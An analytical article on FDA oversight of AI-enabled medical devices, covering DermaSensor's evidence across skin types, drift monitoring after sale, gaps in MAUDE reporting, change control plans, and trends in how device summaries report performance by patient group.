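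FDA was less careful elsewhere in the document. It states that the device improved doctors' performance on melanoma for patients aged 40 and over with skin types I to VI. But the table that follows includes no type VI melanomas from the study of doctors using the device. For type IV, doctors' sensitivity fell from 72.7% to 57.8% after they saw the device's result. Those figures come from only two lesions, which is too few to show that the device made doctors worse, but they don't support the claim of improvement either.

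DermaSensor makes a stronger claim, reporting similar sensitivity and specificity in skin types I to III and IV to VI, and quotes a member of its scientific advisory board who calls the findings "highly encouraging". For melanoma, finding no clear difference is very weak evidence that the device performs similarly in both groups, because one group had only 12 cases.

FDA responded to the gaps in different ways. The study had enrolled adults from the age of 22, but FDA authorised the device only for patients aged 40 and over. In the youngest group, the device had caught five of seven melanomas. The authorised use still included patients with darker skin, but with a warning. According to the listed limitations, there is less data on melanoma in skin types IV to VI, and the decision to refer these patients should rest primarily on "clinical concern", meaning that the doctor should not rely much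 on the device. FDA also required the company to test the device after authorisation in groups representative of the US population, as The Hospitalist reported at the time.

Getting better data before authorisation would have been hard because melanoma is rare in people with darker skin. At the rate in the main study, finding 139 melanomas in patients with skin types IV to VI would take about 3,200 such patients, more than three times as many people as the whole study enrolled. Waiting for that data would also have delayed a device that may help many patients. But the argument for authorising first depends on the follow-up being good enough to show how well the device works in patients with darker skin.

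The follow-up study looks too small for that. According to FindATrial's *Evaluating the DermaSensor device for detecting melanoma*, a copy of the official registry entry, the company plans to enrol 396 patients at two sites, in Florida and North Carolina. Patients of any ethnic group can join if they are at least 40 and have a lesion suspicious for melanoma, and the entry criteria do not mention skin type. If the patients resemble those in the main study, about five melanomas will be in people with skin types IV to VI. Even if the company recruited only people with those skin types, it could expect about 17 melanomas. BiotechHunter's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study* lists April 2027 as the expected date for the main results, more than three years after FDA let the device onto the market.

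The company may be steering recruitment in ways the registry entry doesn't show, or planning other studies. According to FDA's summary of a 2022 panel meeting on this technology, its advisers unanimously supported including all skin types. They were willing to accept some of that data after authorisation, but worried that companies might then lose the motivation to collect it.

FDA has since written firmer rules for a related type of device. The Federal Register's final order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), covers skin-lesion devices for dermatologists and other doctors trained in skin cancer. It moved them from Class III to Class II, so new ones can now use the 510(k) route. Most panel members had wanted more information on how such devices perform in real use before FDA made special controls for them. FDA disagreed and went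 ahead, but accepted that devices may perform differently in different groups and added requirements in response.

Companies must now test these devices across ages, body sites and skin types, and analyse performance by group. The label must describe the patients in the training data, give performance for all clinically relevant groups and name any group for which the company has not validated the device. Companies must also collect data after sale unless FDA decides this is unnecessary. These special controls are sensible, but they cover only one small category of device. They also don't make an analysis by skin type with 12 melanomas any more informative than it was in 2024.

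### When a company has good reason to leave groups out

Not every device needs results by race. There is no obvious reason why a program that sorts scans into a work list or reduces noise in an MRI image would work differently in Black and White patients, and the make of scanner probably matters much more. Pew Charitable Trusts, which wants FDA to require basic demographic information from every company, asks for performance by group only "where appropriate".

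It is hard to know in advance which groups a device will perform differently in. Walston and colleagues point out that AI can recognise a patient's sex and race from medical images without being trained to, and may use them as a shortcut. A developer's idea of which groups matter may therefore differ from what the model has learned. They recommend reporting patients' demographics even if nobody expects a difference. This seems right for the number of patients in each group, which is easy to report. Comparing accuracy between groups is harder because each comparison needs many patients, so it makes more sense to start with the groups for which doctors have a specific reason to worry, such as those defined by skin type for a device that works with light.

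Companies also can't report information that hospitals never recorded. Patients have a right not to state their race, and many stored scans don't include it. Race was unknown for 23% of the people in DermaSensor's training data. More than half of the devices authorised in 2024 came from companies outside the United States, and hospitals elsewhere may not record race, or may use categories that mean little to an American reader. Reporting on very small groups also raises a privacy problem. If a company broke down the results for its seven Black patients by age, sex and diagnosis, someone might be able to recognise one of them.

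Walston and colleagues consider it impractical to demand fuller records from patients. They suggest that researchers label missing data as "unknown" and run a second test on a benchmark dataset with known demographics and enough patients in each group. A company could do the same and describe both tests in a few lines of its summary.

None of these reasons explains why more than half of the 2024 summaries did not give the patients' sex. Hospitals record age and sex for nearly everyone, and scan files normally include both. A company that has tested its device on 300 patients therefore almost always knows how many were women and how many were over 80. It can publish those numbers without identifying anyone.

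## What do summaries say about monitoring and later changes?

Few summaries mention a plan to keep measuring a device's accuracy after it goes on sale. The accuracy figures in a summary come from testing that ended before then, even if they cover every group of patients. Hospitals may use the device for years while their scanners, patients and routines change, and without new measurements nobody can know whether the original figures still hold.

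### Why accuracy changes after clearance

A device can become less accurate even if its software doesn't change. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), in which the agency sought advice on measuring how AI-enabled devices perform in real use, links this "drift" to changes in clinical practice, patients, input data and hospital infrastructure, among other things.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, distinguish two kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the device's inputs change but still relate to the disease in the same way. This could happen to a stroke program when a hospital buys a new make of scanner or begins to treat older patients. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the disease changes. For example, a program might use blood pressure and pulse to predict who will soon need intensive care.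 If doctors begin to treat at-risk patients earlier, fewer patients with the same readings will need intensive care, and the program will overestimate the risk.

A hospital can often detect a change in its inputs without knowing anyone's diagnosis, for instance by comparing this month's scans with last year's. Concept drift is harder to detect because the inputs may look the same. Models that rely on shortcuts are particularly fragile. A model that recognises pneumonia partly by the ward's portable X-ray machine may get worse when the hospital replaces that machine.

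### What monitoring would have to measure

The most direct check is to compare the device's output with the patient's true diagnosis. For a program like ContaCT this is fairly easy, because a radiologist reads the same scans anyway. For other devices, the diagnosis may arrive late or never. If DermaSensor displays "Monitor" and the doctor does not refer the patient, there will probably be no biopsy. If the device missed a melanoma, another clinic may find it a year later without knowing about the earlier reading.

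Hospitals can check the patients a device flags more easily than those it doesn't, because flagged patients usually get further tests. But these checks reveal little about cases the device misses. In the example below, 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, and the device's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% while its specificity stays at 90%.

| Per 1,000 patients | At clearance | After the decline |
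|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 90 | 80 |
| False alerts | 90 | 90 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 50% | 47% |
| Sick patients missed | 10 | 20 |

The program now misses twice as many patients, but a hospital that follows up only the alerts would barely notice. Alerts drop from 180 to 170, which could easily be chance. The hospital could also test a random sample of the patients the program did not flag, but in a sample of 100 it would expect to find about one missed case before the decline and two after it.

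Even a hospital that knows every diagnosis can have too few sick patients to detect a decline quickly. Walston and colleagues' calculation requires 139 sick patients. A hospital that sees 70 a year would need two years to collect them, and its scanners may have changed again by then. A company can get an answer faster by pooling data from many hospitals, but the average could then hide a decline at the one hospital with a new scanner.

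### What companies must report after sale

Federal rules require manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals to report certain harmful events. Babic and colleagues explain that a manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five days if the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. A reportable event can result from poor design, a misleading label or a user's mistake as well as from a broken device.

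FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Doctors, patients and consumers can also submit reports.

If a marketed device breaks FDA's rules, the company may have to correct or remove it, and FDA calls either action a recall. FDA sometimes also requires a study after authorisation, as it did for DermaSensor. But none of these duties requires every company to measure how accurate its device is in use.

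### What MAUDE misses

Babic and colleagues matched 823 cleared AI-enabled devices with 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports (63%): a laboratory system that identifies microbes, and Dario, a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. The article also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but its table shows 82% for the four most-reported product types.

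The researchers warn against concluding that these two products are unsafe. Their makers may report problems more diligently, and MAUDE does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. A low count can also mislead. A platform for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

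Of the 943 reports, 857 concerned malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. These labels are unreliable. Both people who died had used Dario, and neither report gave any reason to blame the device. One injury followed a heart scan analysis that wrongly came back negative. The company investigated and blamed a human analyst, not the software.

Many reports also lack basic facts:

| Missing from the report | AI-enabled devices | Medical devices in general |
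|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter is a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The article gives 73% for the second row, but its counts (610 of 943) work out to 65%. Part of the gap between AI-enabled and other devices may come from Dario, which customers use at home, because they did not always answer the company's follow-up questions. Without a place or date for a wrong result, an investigator can hardly connect it with a new scanner or a recent update.

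The main problem is that MAUDE collects individual events while drift shows up only across many patients, and better forms would not solve it. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be working properly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 of them are ill, something is clearly wrong, but a doctor who sees one patient at a time cannot tell.

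The same applies to missed disease. A company that reports a sensitivity of 90% has already told hospitals to expect the device to miss one in ten cases of the disease. If it starts missing two in ten, each extra miss looks like the ones they expected. Babic and colleagues add that doctors may stop looking at a triage program that is no use, so nobody has a reason to file a report.

Underreporting of adverse events affects all medical devices. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a systematic review, mentions staff who do not connect an event with a device, staff who do not know how to report one, and a common culture of not reporting. With AI, failure to connect the event with the device is probably the most important of these, because software that misses a tumour does not show an error message.

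This makes the low counts in other studies hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports, including one death, for 36 of the 691 devices they studied (5.2%). The other 655 devices may have caused no harm, or any harm may have gone unnoticed or unreported.

An analysis of 266 MAUDE reports, described in Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, found that 82% involved problems with acquiring the data the AI needed. Only 11% involved problems with the device itself, including its algorithm. Hospitals should take the data problems seriously, because a good model can fail when its input is poor. The 11% figure may understate algorithm failures, since staff can notice a failed scan much more easily than a wrong answer on a good one.

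It is also hard to tell from MAUDE whether adding AI has made a device more dangerous. The Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* examines TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. In the roughly three years before its maker added machine learning in 2021, FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. FDA has received more unconfirmed reports since then. Comparing the two periods fairly would require knowing how many operations used the system in each and whether the AI contributed to the injuries.

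MAUDE was designed to find sudden, visible failures, such as an alert that never arrives, and it is still useful for that. A hospital should not treat the absence of reports as evidence that a program is as accurate as it was at clearance.

### How companies change a cleared device

A company that finds its device has become less accurate can retrain the model, but a significant change generally needs a new clearance, which takes time. Yuba and Iwasaki (2023), in *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market*, studied eight AI products for detecting, diagnosing or triaging disease that companies had changed and resubmitted to FDA. Companies filed the 11 resubmissions an average of 348 days after the previous authorisation. Six of the resubmissions added support for another manufacturer's imaging equipment.

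Companies often tested the new version of a device less thoroughly than the first. The original GI Genius, which marks polyps during a colonoscopy, went through a randomised trial of 700 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the device and 40.4% without it. To support another make of endoscope, the company compared the old and new versions on 40 stored videos. That test seems proportionate to the change, but it doesn't show whether doctors still find more adenomas with the device.

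Some summaries included even less detail. The summary for version 3.0 of ProFound, a breast cancer detector, stated that specificity had improved but gave no details of the test. The summaries for two of the three updates to Transpara, another breast cancer program, gave no information on test methods.

### Change control plans, step by step

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a company get permission for later changes when it first submits the device. FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and issued final guidance in December 2024. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. A plan has three parts, according to both the December 2024 version and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025): a description of the changes, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact.

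The 2024 text illustrates these with a hypothetical program that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to reduce false alarms.

The company first describes its planned change, which is to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms without lowering sensitivity. FDA recommends listing only a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. Retraining on new data and adding support for other scanners can both qualify. The company also says how often it expects to update the software, whether updates will install automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

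The modification protocol comes next and sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The company sets the criteria for passing in advance. In the example, the new version must raise significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original's. If the new version fails and the company cannot resolve the problem, it records the failure and does not release that version.

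The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. It also covers the combined effect of all the changes, because changes that are harmless separately might cause problems together.

FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Once it has authorised both, the company can make the listed changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol. If the retrained model could also predict instability before onset, and the company wanted to advertise this, it would need a new submission because the plan contained no test of such predictions. A company that departs from its plan in other ways may also need a new submission, and can face legal action if it makes the change without a required one.

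One recommendation is that the company compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous one, to guard against the gradual loss of accuracy possible in a chain of 510(k) clearances. If a program lost two percentage points of sensitivity with every update and the allowed margin were three points, it would fail the comparison with the original at the second update, when the total loss reached four points.

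The comparison is only as reliable as the test data. A company that tries many versions on the same stored scans will eventually find one that does well partly by luck. In its guidance, FDA raises this problem and asks companies how they will prevent it, but leaves the method to them.

### What a plan does not guarantee

A plan allows a company to make authorised changes to its device but does not require them. According to FDA's 2024 text, a company can leave an authorised change unmade without breaking its plan, so a device with a plan can still drift.

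Some of the guidance's questions about monitoring closely match the gaps in MAUDE. They cover how a company will track wrong diagnoses that do not count as adverse events, how it will notice a decline in particular groups of patients, and whether it can return to an earlier version if an update goes wrong. These are good questions, but the guidance is not binding. It also lets a company explain why it considers monitoring beyond the general rules unnecessary, and it applies only to companies that want a plan.

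FDA recommends that the public summary describe the planned changes, the tests, the performance each update must reach and how users will hear about updates. Companies can leave out trade secrets. An update made under the plan needs no new submission, so there is no new summary. The summary on FDA's website may therefore describe a version that hospitals no longer use. For current performance, hospitals have to rely on the device's labelling, which FDA recommends that companies update.

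A competitor that names the device as its predicate must compare its own product with the version FDA reviewed, even if updates have since made the device more accurate. It can use the updated version for comparison only after FDA clears that version in a later submission.

### How many devices have a plan

FDA has authorised plans through all three routes, according to Healthcare Dive. Almarie and colleagues read the public documents for the 168 AI-enabled devices authorised in 2024 and found that the documents for 28 devices (16.7%) mentioned a plan.

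| Devices authorised in 2024 | With a plan | All devices | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 15 | 125 | 12% |
| Other specialties | 13 | 43 | 30% |
| US companies | 17 | 71 | 24% |
| Companies elsewhere | 11 | 97 | 11% |

The researchers suggest that many companies are unsure how to use the plans. Timing probably matters at least as much. They describe their study as the first since FDA's 2024 guidance, but FDA published the final text on 4 December 2024, and the median device in the study spent 162 days in review. Nearly all of these companies must have submitted their devices when only a draft existed. The 16.7% is therefore better treated as a baseline than as a measure of the guidance's effect.

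The true share may also be somewhat higher, because summaries can omit a plan and files were missing for three devices. The data also contain some apparent errors, such as identical ranges of sensitivity and specificity in the published table for a sepsis test and an unrelated radiology program. The count of 28 is probably more reliable than the individual accuracy figures, because it is simpler to determine whether a document mentions a plan.

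Those figures matter for monitoring because a hospital can't detect a decline in a device's performance without knowing how well it performed initially. About seven in ten of the summaries don't give both sensitivity and specificity. In their discussion, Almarie and colleagues say that less than a fifth give both, but their results show 29.2%.

Salih and colleagues found traceability in only 3.9% of summaries. Evidence of actual monitoring is probably even rarer, since it is just one part of traceability.

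### FDA's request for advice

On 30 September 2025, FDA requested public comments by 1 December on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The agency acknowledged that many devices are evaluated mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change.

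FDA asked which performance measures people use, what should trigger a closer look and how people respond when performance declines. It also asked about the merits of automated monitoring and expert review. It was most interested in methods already working at scale in clinics. This suggests that FDA had not settled on a method of its own, although it had already authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices.

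Several of FDA's questions were about data, including how to combine sources such as health records and device logs. Combining them may be the hardest practical problem. The company knows its model and can see when the software's output changes, but the hospital usually has the diagnoses that would show whether the output was right, so neither can measure sensitivity without the other's help. FDA also asked how to protect patients' privacy when companies and hospitals share data.

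The request was for discussion only and did not propose new rules. The company generally decides whether to measure accuracy after clearance, except in a few categories with special controls, such as optical skin-lesion devices.

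## Has reporting improved over the years of clearance?

If the Good Machine Learning Practice (GMLP) principles of October 2021 influenced what companies report, newer summaries should contain more information than older ones. Three research teams have compared them. One found a small improvement, another found that companies reported some things more often and others less often, and the third found no clear trend. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams studied different years and counted different things.

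### A small rise on a 17-item score

Mehta, Komanduri and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices*, scored the summaries of 1,012 AI-enabled devices that FDA had authorised by December 2024. The 17 items in their score cover how the company developed its model and how well the model performs. The average summary scored 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no performance figure.

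The researchers then compared summaries from before and after the GMLP principles. The later ones scored 0.88 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23). Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but it is less than one extra item per summary. If about two-thirds of the summaries came after the principles, the average rose from roughly 2.7 to 3.6. Even if the true gain were at the top of the interval, the average later summary would omit more than 13 of the 17 items.

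A total score also does not show which items changed. Two summaries that each score four points may have no item in common, and a hospital may care much more about one item than another.

This is a before-and-after comparison of different devices, so anything else that changed over the same years could also have raised the score. Reporting may already have been improving. Counts of authorisations by period in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) suggest that the average device in the later group reached the market four or five years after the average device in the earlier one. A steady rise of about 0.2 points a year, with no change of pace in 2021, would produce the same 0.88-point difference.

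The date of clearance also doesn't cleanly separate devices from before and after the principles. FDA typically takes about five months to clear an AI-enabled device, so many devices cleared in the winter after the principles came out had been submitted before the principles existed. Most of the companies had probably finished their tests by then. They could still amend the summary, but they couldn't easily add patients to a completed study. If the principles had an effect, a comparison by date of clearance would understate it.

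### More on bias, less on safety

Lin and colleagues looked at individual items instead of a total. They divided their 691 devices into an earlier group of 437 and a later group of 254. FDA cleared the last device in the later group in July 2023.

| Item | Earlier group (437) | Later group (254) |
|---|---|---|
| Test or validation data available online | 7 (1.6%) | 72 (28.3%) |
| Assessment of bias | 11 (2.5%) | 49 (19.3%) |
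| Retrospective or prospective data | 172 (39.4%) | 133 (52.4%) |
| Efficacy results | 104 (23.8%) | 91 (35.8%) |
| Safety assessment results | 161 (36.8%) | 34 (13.4%) |
| Related peer-reviewed publication | 191 (43.7%) | 81 (31.9%) |

All these differences are too large to attribute to chance. The article also reports that the number of devices with clinical outcomes rose from five to 28. Those add up to 33, but elsewhere the article counts only three devices with patient outcomes and five with results on efficiency. The row may be mislabelled, since the article also counts 33 devices with a figure for overall accuracy.

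The dividing line between the two groups is probably the end of 2021, not the start of that year as the article's text states. The article's table labels the earlier group "1995-2021", and that group's 437 devices must include many from 2021, because Alshahrani's counts, which come from a later version of FDA's list, show only 346 authorisations up to the end of 2020. If so, the later group consists of devices cleared after the GMLP principles, which makes the comparison more relevant to those principles than the article suggests.

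The increase in bias assessments is the most useful result for hospitals, because Lin and colleagues counted an assessment only if the summary reported performance separately for different patient groups. Still, 205 of the 254 newer summaries (81%) included no such assessment.

The fall in publications is much harder to interpret. The team began collecting its data in July 2023 and finished reading the summaries in January 2024. By then, researchers had had at least five years to write about a device cleared in 2018, but only months to write about one cleared in mid-2023. The newer devices may eventually catch up. A fair comparison would count only papers published within a fixed time of each clearance, such as two years. The share of devices with adverse event reports also fell, from 7.1% to 2.0%, but the newer devices had also had less time to accumulate reports.

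A summary describes work done before clearance, so time on the market cannot explain the fall in safety assessments. The fall may partly reflect how broad the category of safety assessment is. The article's examples include a heart monitor whose maker tested its electrical safety and the materials that touch the skin, and a program for brain images whose maker compared its output with experts' labels and checked that repeated scans gave the same result. A company could describe the second kind of test as a performance study, and a reader might then not count it as a safety assessment.

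Lin and colleagues found no clear change in how often summaries listed risks to health or claimed to meet international standards, which also relate to safety. If companies had become more secretive about safety in general, those figures would probably have fallen too.

The studies themselves don't seem to have become stronger. More of the newer summaries stated whether the data were retrospective or prospective, but among those that did, the tests still usually used stored, retrospective data, and the balance between the two types did not clearly change. The balance between observational and controlled studies did not clearly change either.

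### No clear trend from 2021 to 2025

Salih and colleagues studied only summaries from 2021 onwards, so they have almost nothing from before the principles. On their main measure, 128 of the 519 summaries they included had evidence on at least three of the six FUTURE-AI principles.

Salih and colleagues estimated how the odds of a summary reaching that standard changed with each year of clearance. Odds are the number of summaries that reach it divided by the number that don't, so a share of 25% means odds of one to three. The odds ratio was 1.02 a year, so the odds rose by about 2% with each later year. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.88 to 1.19. They conclude that the comprehensiveness of reporting "has not meaningfully improved".

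The interval is too wide for that conclusion. It looks narrow because it describes one year's change, but that change compounds over the four years from 2021 to 2025. The lower limit becomes 0.88⁴, or about 0.60, and the upper limit becomes about 2.0. The last column below shows what this would mean if 25% of summaries had met the standard in 2021.

| | Odds ratio for one year | Odds ratio for four years | Share in 2025 |
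|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.88 | 0.60 | 17% |
| Best estimate | 1.02 | 1.08 | 27% |
| Upper limit | 1.19 | 2.01 | 40% |

The data are therefore compatible with both a marked fall in the odds of reporting and a doubling of them. They are not good evidence of improvement, though they also don't show that reporting stayed the same.

The results for individual principles changed much more than the combined measure. The share of included summaries with evidence of fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while the share with evidence of usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. These changes largely cancel out in a count of principles. A threshold of three also misses any company that moves from one principle to two.

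Salih and colleagues do not say how many summaries they included from each year, but the two percentages for 2021 are consistent with a total of 47, with six summaries containing evidence of fairness and 17 containing evidence of usability, or with a multiple of those numbers. Even if there were only 47 summaries, chance is unlikely to explain either change.

The other principles show no steady trend. Robustness stayed between 50.3% and 67.5%. Universality reached 45.5% in 2024 and then dropped sharply. Traceability remained low throughout. Explainability never exceeded 5.5% and was absent in 2023.

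The team's choice of sample could distort all these trends. The percentages leave out the 586 summaries excluded for lack of evidence, and the article doesn't say how many came from each year. Suppose each of two years had 200 summaries, and 100 passed the screening in the first year and 150 in the second. If in both years a quarter of the included summaries covered three principles, the analysis would show no change, even though the number of summaries with that much evidence had risen from 25 to about 38. If fewer summaries had passed the screening in the second year than in the first, the analysis would have hidden a decline.

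The keyword search may also have exaggerated the rise in fairness reporting. Its terms included "bias" and "fairness", which have become common in discussions of medical AI. If companies started using these words for comparisons they had previously described in plainer language, the search would find more evidence even if the comparisons were the same. Lin and colleagues did not depend on a keyword search, so the increase they found in bias assessments doesn't have this weakness.

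### How the three results fit together

| | Mehta and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Salih and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries analysed | 1,012 | 691 | 519 of 1,105 |
| Periods compared | Before and after the 2021 principles | Up to about the end of 2021, and from then to July 2023 | Each year from 2021 to 2025 |
| Measure | Average score out of 17 | Share of summaries with each item | Odds of covering at least three of six principles |
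| Result | Up by 0.88 points | Four items up, two down | No clear trend |

Mehta et al. and Lin et al. compare newer summaries with much older ones, while Salih et al. compare newer summaries with one another. Reporting could have improved around 2021 and then levelled off, which would fit all three results. It could also have improved slowly throughout, because the confidence interval in Salih et al. is easily wide enough to include a slow rise. The published figures don't show which happened.

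The evidence of improvement is strongest for the reporting of results by patient group. Lin and colleagues found a large increase in this reporting up to 2023, and Salih and colleagues found a large increase that continued to 2025. Their percentages can't be combined into a single series, because one team calculated them from all summaries and the other only from the summaries it had included. But both teams found a change in the same direction, using different methods.

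Summaries as a whole have probably improved slightly since the years before 2021, but they started from such a low level that most of the 17 items are still likely to be missing from a recent summary.

### Comparing one audit with another

Researchers also look for trends by comparing new audits with older ones. For example, Almarie and colleagues compare their 2024 figure for the reporting of race or ethnicity with the 3.6% found in an earlier audit. The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

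Such comparisons can be misleading, as the figures for patients' age illustrate. Muralidharan and colleagues found age in 134 of 692 summaries (19.4%), while *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* reports it for 242 of 876 devices (27.6%). The two teams more likely used different rules for what counts as information on age than found an improvement in reporting. Had both teams used the same rules, and if the larger set contains all the devices in the smaller one, 108 of the 184 additional devices (about 59%) would have to report age, three times the earlier rate.

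Even with shared rules, human readers in one test by Li and colleagues agreed only 91% of the time about how companies had validated their devices. Such disagreement matters less when one team reads old and new summaries in the same way, because its mistakes should affect both sets of summaries about equally. This is a good reason to give the three studies above more weight than comparisons between audits.

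Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 published studies of commercial radiology products and found that the odds of a study reporting patient numbers by sex, age or race rose by about 6.5% with each year of publication. The increase was clearest for age, and there was no sign of one for race or ethnicity. It is unclear whether studies also became more likely to report the product's performance in each group. The odds ratio for that was 1.039 a year, with an interval of 0.959 to 1.127. Over ten years, that interval is compatible with anything from a fall of about a third in the odds to more than a tripling.

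### What could change a summary

The GMLP principles are voluntary and don't cover the public summary, so a company could keep using its old format. In its draft guidance of January 2025, FDA asks for more information, but *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* points out that the guidance treats transparency and explainability as "important factors", not requirements. The guidance also came too late to affect the devices studied by Mehta and colleagues or by Lin and colleagues.

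FDA's reviewers may have had more influence than its published advice. In *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*, Carey reports the views of Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter, Dana-Farber Cancer Institute researchers who have helped develop FDA-cleared devices. They say the agency's flexible approach has produced testing standards for particular kinds of device that it has not explicitly written down. In their experience, FDA expects test data from several clinical sites not used to train the model, and from patients who resemble the intended population. *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, also by developers of cleared devices, similarly refers to "unwritten rules".

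If reviewers began asking more often for results by age and sex, companies would have those results ready and could add them to the summary with little extra work. This could explain part of the rise in reporting on bias. But nobody outside FDA knows when such an unwritten rule took effect, so researchers can't check whether the summaries changed at the same time.

The kinds of device that FDA authorises have also changed. By Alshahrani's count, scanners and other imaging systems made up 14.2% of authorisations in 2016–2019, 29.6% in 2020–2022 and 25.4% since then. The AI in these machines often sharpens images or positions the patient, so their makers have less reason to report sensitivity or compare groups of patients.

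A shift of this size can hide progress. Suppose 20% of software summaries and 2% of scanner summaries compare groups of patients. If scanners go from 14% to 30% of all devices, the overall rate falls from 17.5% to 14.6%, even though the rate for each type of device is unchanged. If the software rate rises from 20% to 24% over the same period, the overall rate stays at about 17%, and an auditor who looked only at that figure would find no progress.

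FDA's classification of radiology software also changed around the time of the principles. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025) found in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* that the most common product code from 2016 to 2020 was a general code for software that manages and processes medical images. From 2021 to 2024, the most common was a more specific code whose definition mentions AI and the data used to train it. Companies that file under the newer code have an obvious reason to describe their models, so some of the improvement after 2021 could come from this change.

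Reporting may be slow to improve because companies reuse old summaries. The 1,614 entries that Alshahrani studied cover only about 1,195 distinct devices, because companies often return to FDA with a new version. The 35 entries from Aidoc, which makes software that alerts radiologists to urgent scans, cover just six product names. A company would naturally start from the summary FDA accepted last time and change only what is new. Lotter says that less information becomes public when a company modifies a device and has it cleared again. As updates make up more of the list, this would lower the average level of reporting even if first-time summaries were improving.

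Nobody seems to have measured how much companies copy from earlier AI summaries, so this explanation remains a guess. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* compares the wording of devices' descriptions and intended uses with that of their predicates. Researchers could compare the passages on testing in the same way. If their wording hardly changes between versions, copying is a likely reason for the slow progress.

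Repeated entries also make the results look more precise than they are. Ten nearly identical summaries from one company provide much less information about general practice than ten summaries from different companies. Alshahrani's statistical models account for this by grouping entries from the same manufacturer. Salih and colleagues describe no such adjustment, so their confidence interval should probably be wider still.

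### Why the effect of guidance is still unknown

None of the three studies can measure how the GMLP principles affected summaries, because none has a comparison group of similar devices to which the principles did not apply. Mehta and colleagues and Lin and colleagues can show that later summaries differ from earlier ones, but the new product code, the changing mix of devices and reviewers' requests could all have contributed. Salih and colleagues' data start in the year FDA issued the principles, so their study can't compare the trends before and after.

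A better study would compare summaries of AI-enabled devices with summaries of devices without AI. FDA clears thousands of devices without AI under the same rule on summaries, and many of their summaries report tests on patients. Suppose that after 2021 the share of summaries giving patients' sex rose by 15 percentage points among AI-enabled devices and by 12 points among comparable devices without AI. Most of the rise would probably have a cause common to both, and the principles for AI could explain about three points. Researchers would also have to compare similar types of device, count repeated versions of a device together, and sort devices by submission date instead of clearance date. Nearly all the information they need is in FDA's public database.

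## Does silence in a summary mean that the work was not done?

When a summary gives no results by age or sex, the company may never have compared the groups, or it may have compared them without sending FDA the results. It may also have sent the results to FDA but left them out of the summary, or published them elsewhere, such as in a journal article or the user manual.

An audit of summaries cannot distinguish between these explanations. Salih and colleagues found evidence of fairness in about 12% of summaries. The table shows two hypothetical markets that would each produce that figure.

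| Per 100 companies | Most test, few report | Few test, most report |
|---|---|---|
| Compared accuracy between groups | 60 | 15 |
| Put the results in the summary | 12 | 12 |
| Left the results out, or had none | 88 | 88 |
| Did the work but left it out | 48 | 3 |

If most companies test but few of those report it, more than half of the summaries that don't mention testing come from companies that did test. If few companies test but most of those report it, the share is only 3%. Researchers need evidence from outside the summaries to find out which case is closer to the real market.

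| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Not tested | The company states that it did no such test |
| Tested but not submitted | A trial registry or article describes a test completed before the submission, and FDA's file does not contain it |
| Submitted but left out of the summary | The result appears in a released copy of the submission |
| Published elsewhere | An article, manual or website gives the result for the same version of the device |

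Windecker and colleagues found 218 summaries in which the company stated that there had been no clinical study. When a summary is silent, the hardest explanation to confirm is that the company tested its device and did not submit the result, because even a complete copy of FDA's file contains only what the company sent.

### What FDA asks for and how it defines transparency

FDA's advice to developers suggests that many results missing from public summaries are in its files. Petrick and colleagues tell companies to collect patients' demographics and the make and model of the scanner along with the images. They also describe subgroup analyses by age, sex, race, type of scanner and type of disease as an important part of testing. FDA mostly uses these results to label the device, but they can become critical to its decision if the company makes a specific claim about a group.

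A company could therefore send FDA its results by age, put them in the manual and leave them out of the summary. The article doesn't show how often this happens.

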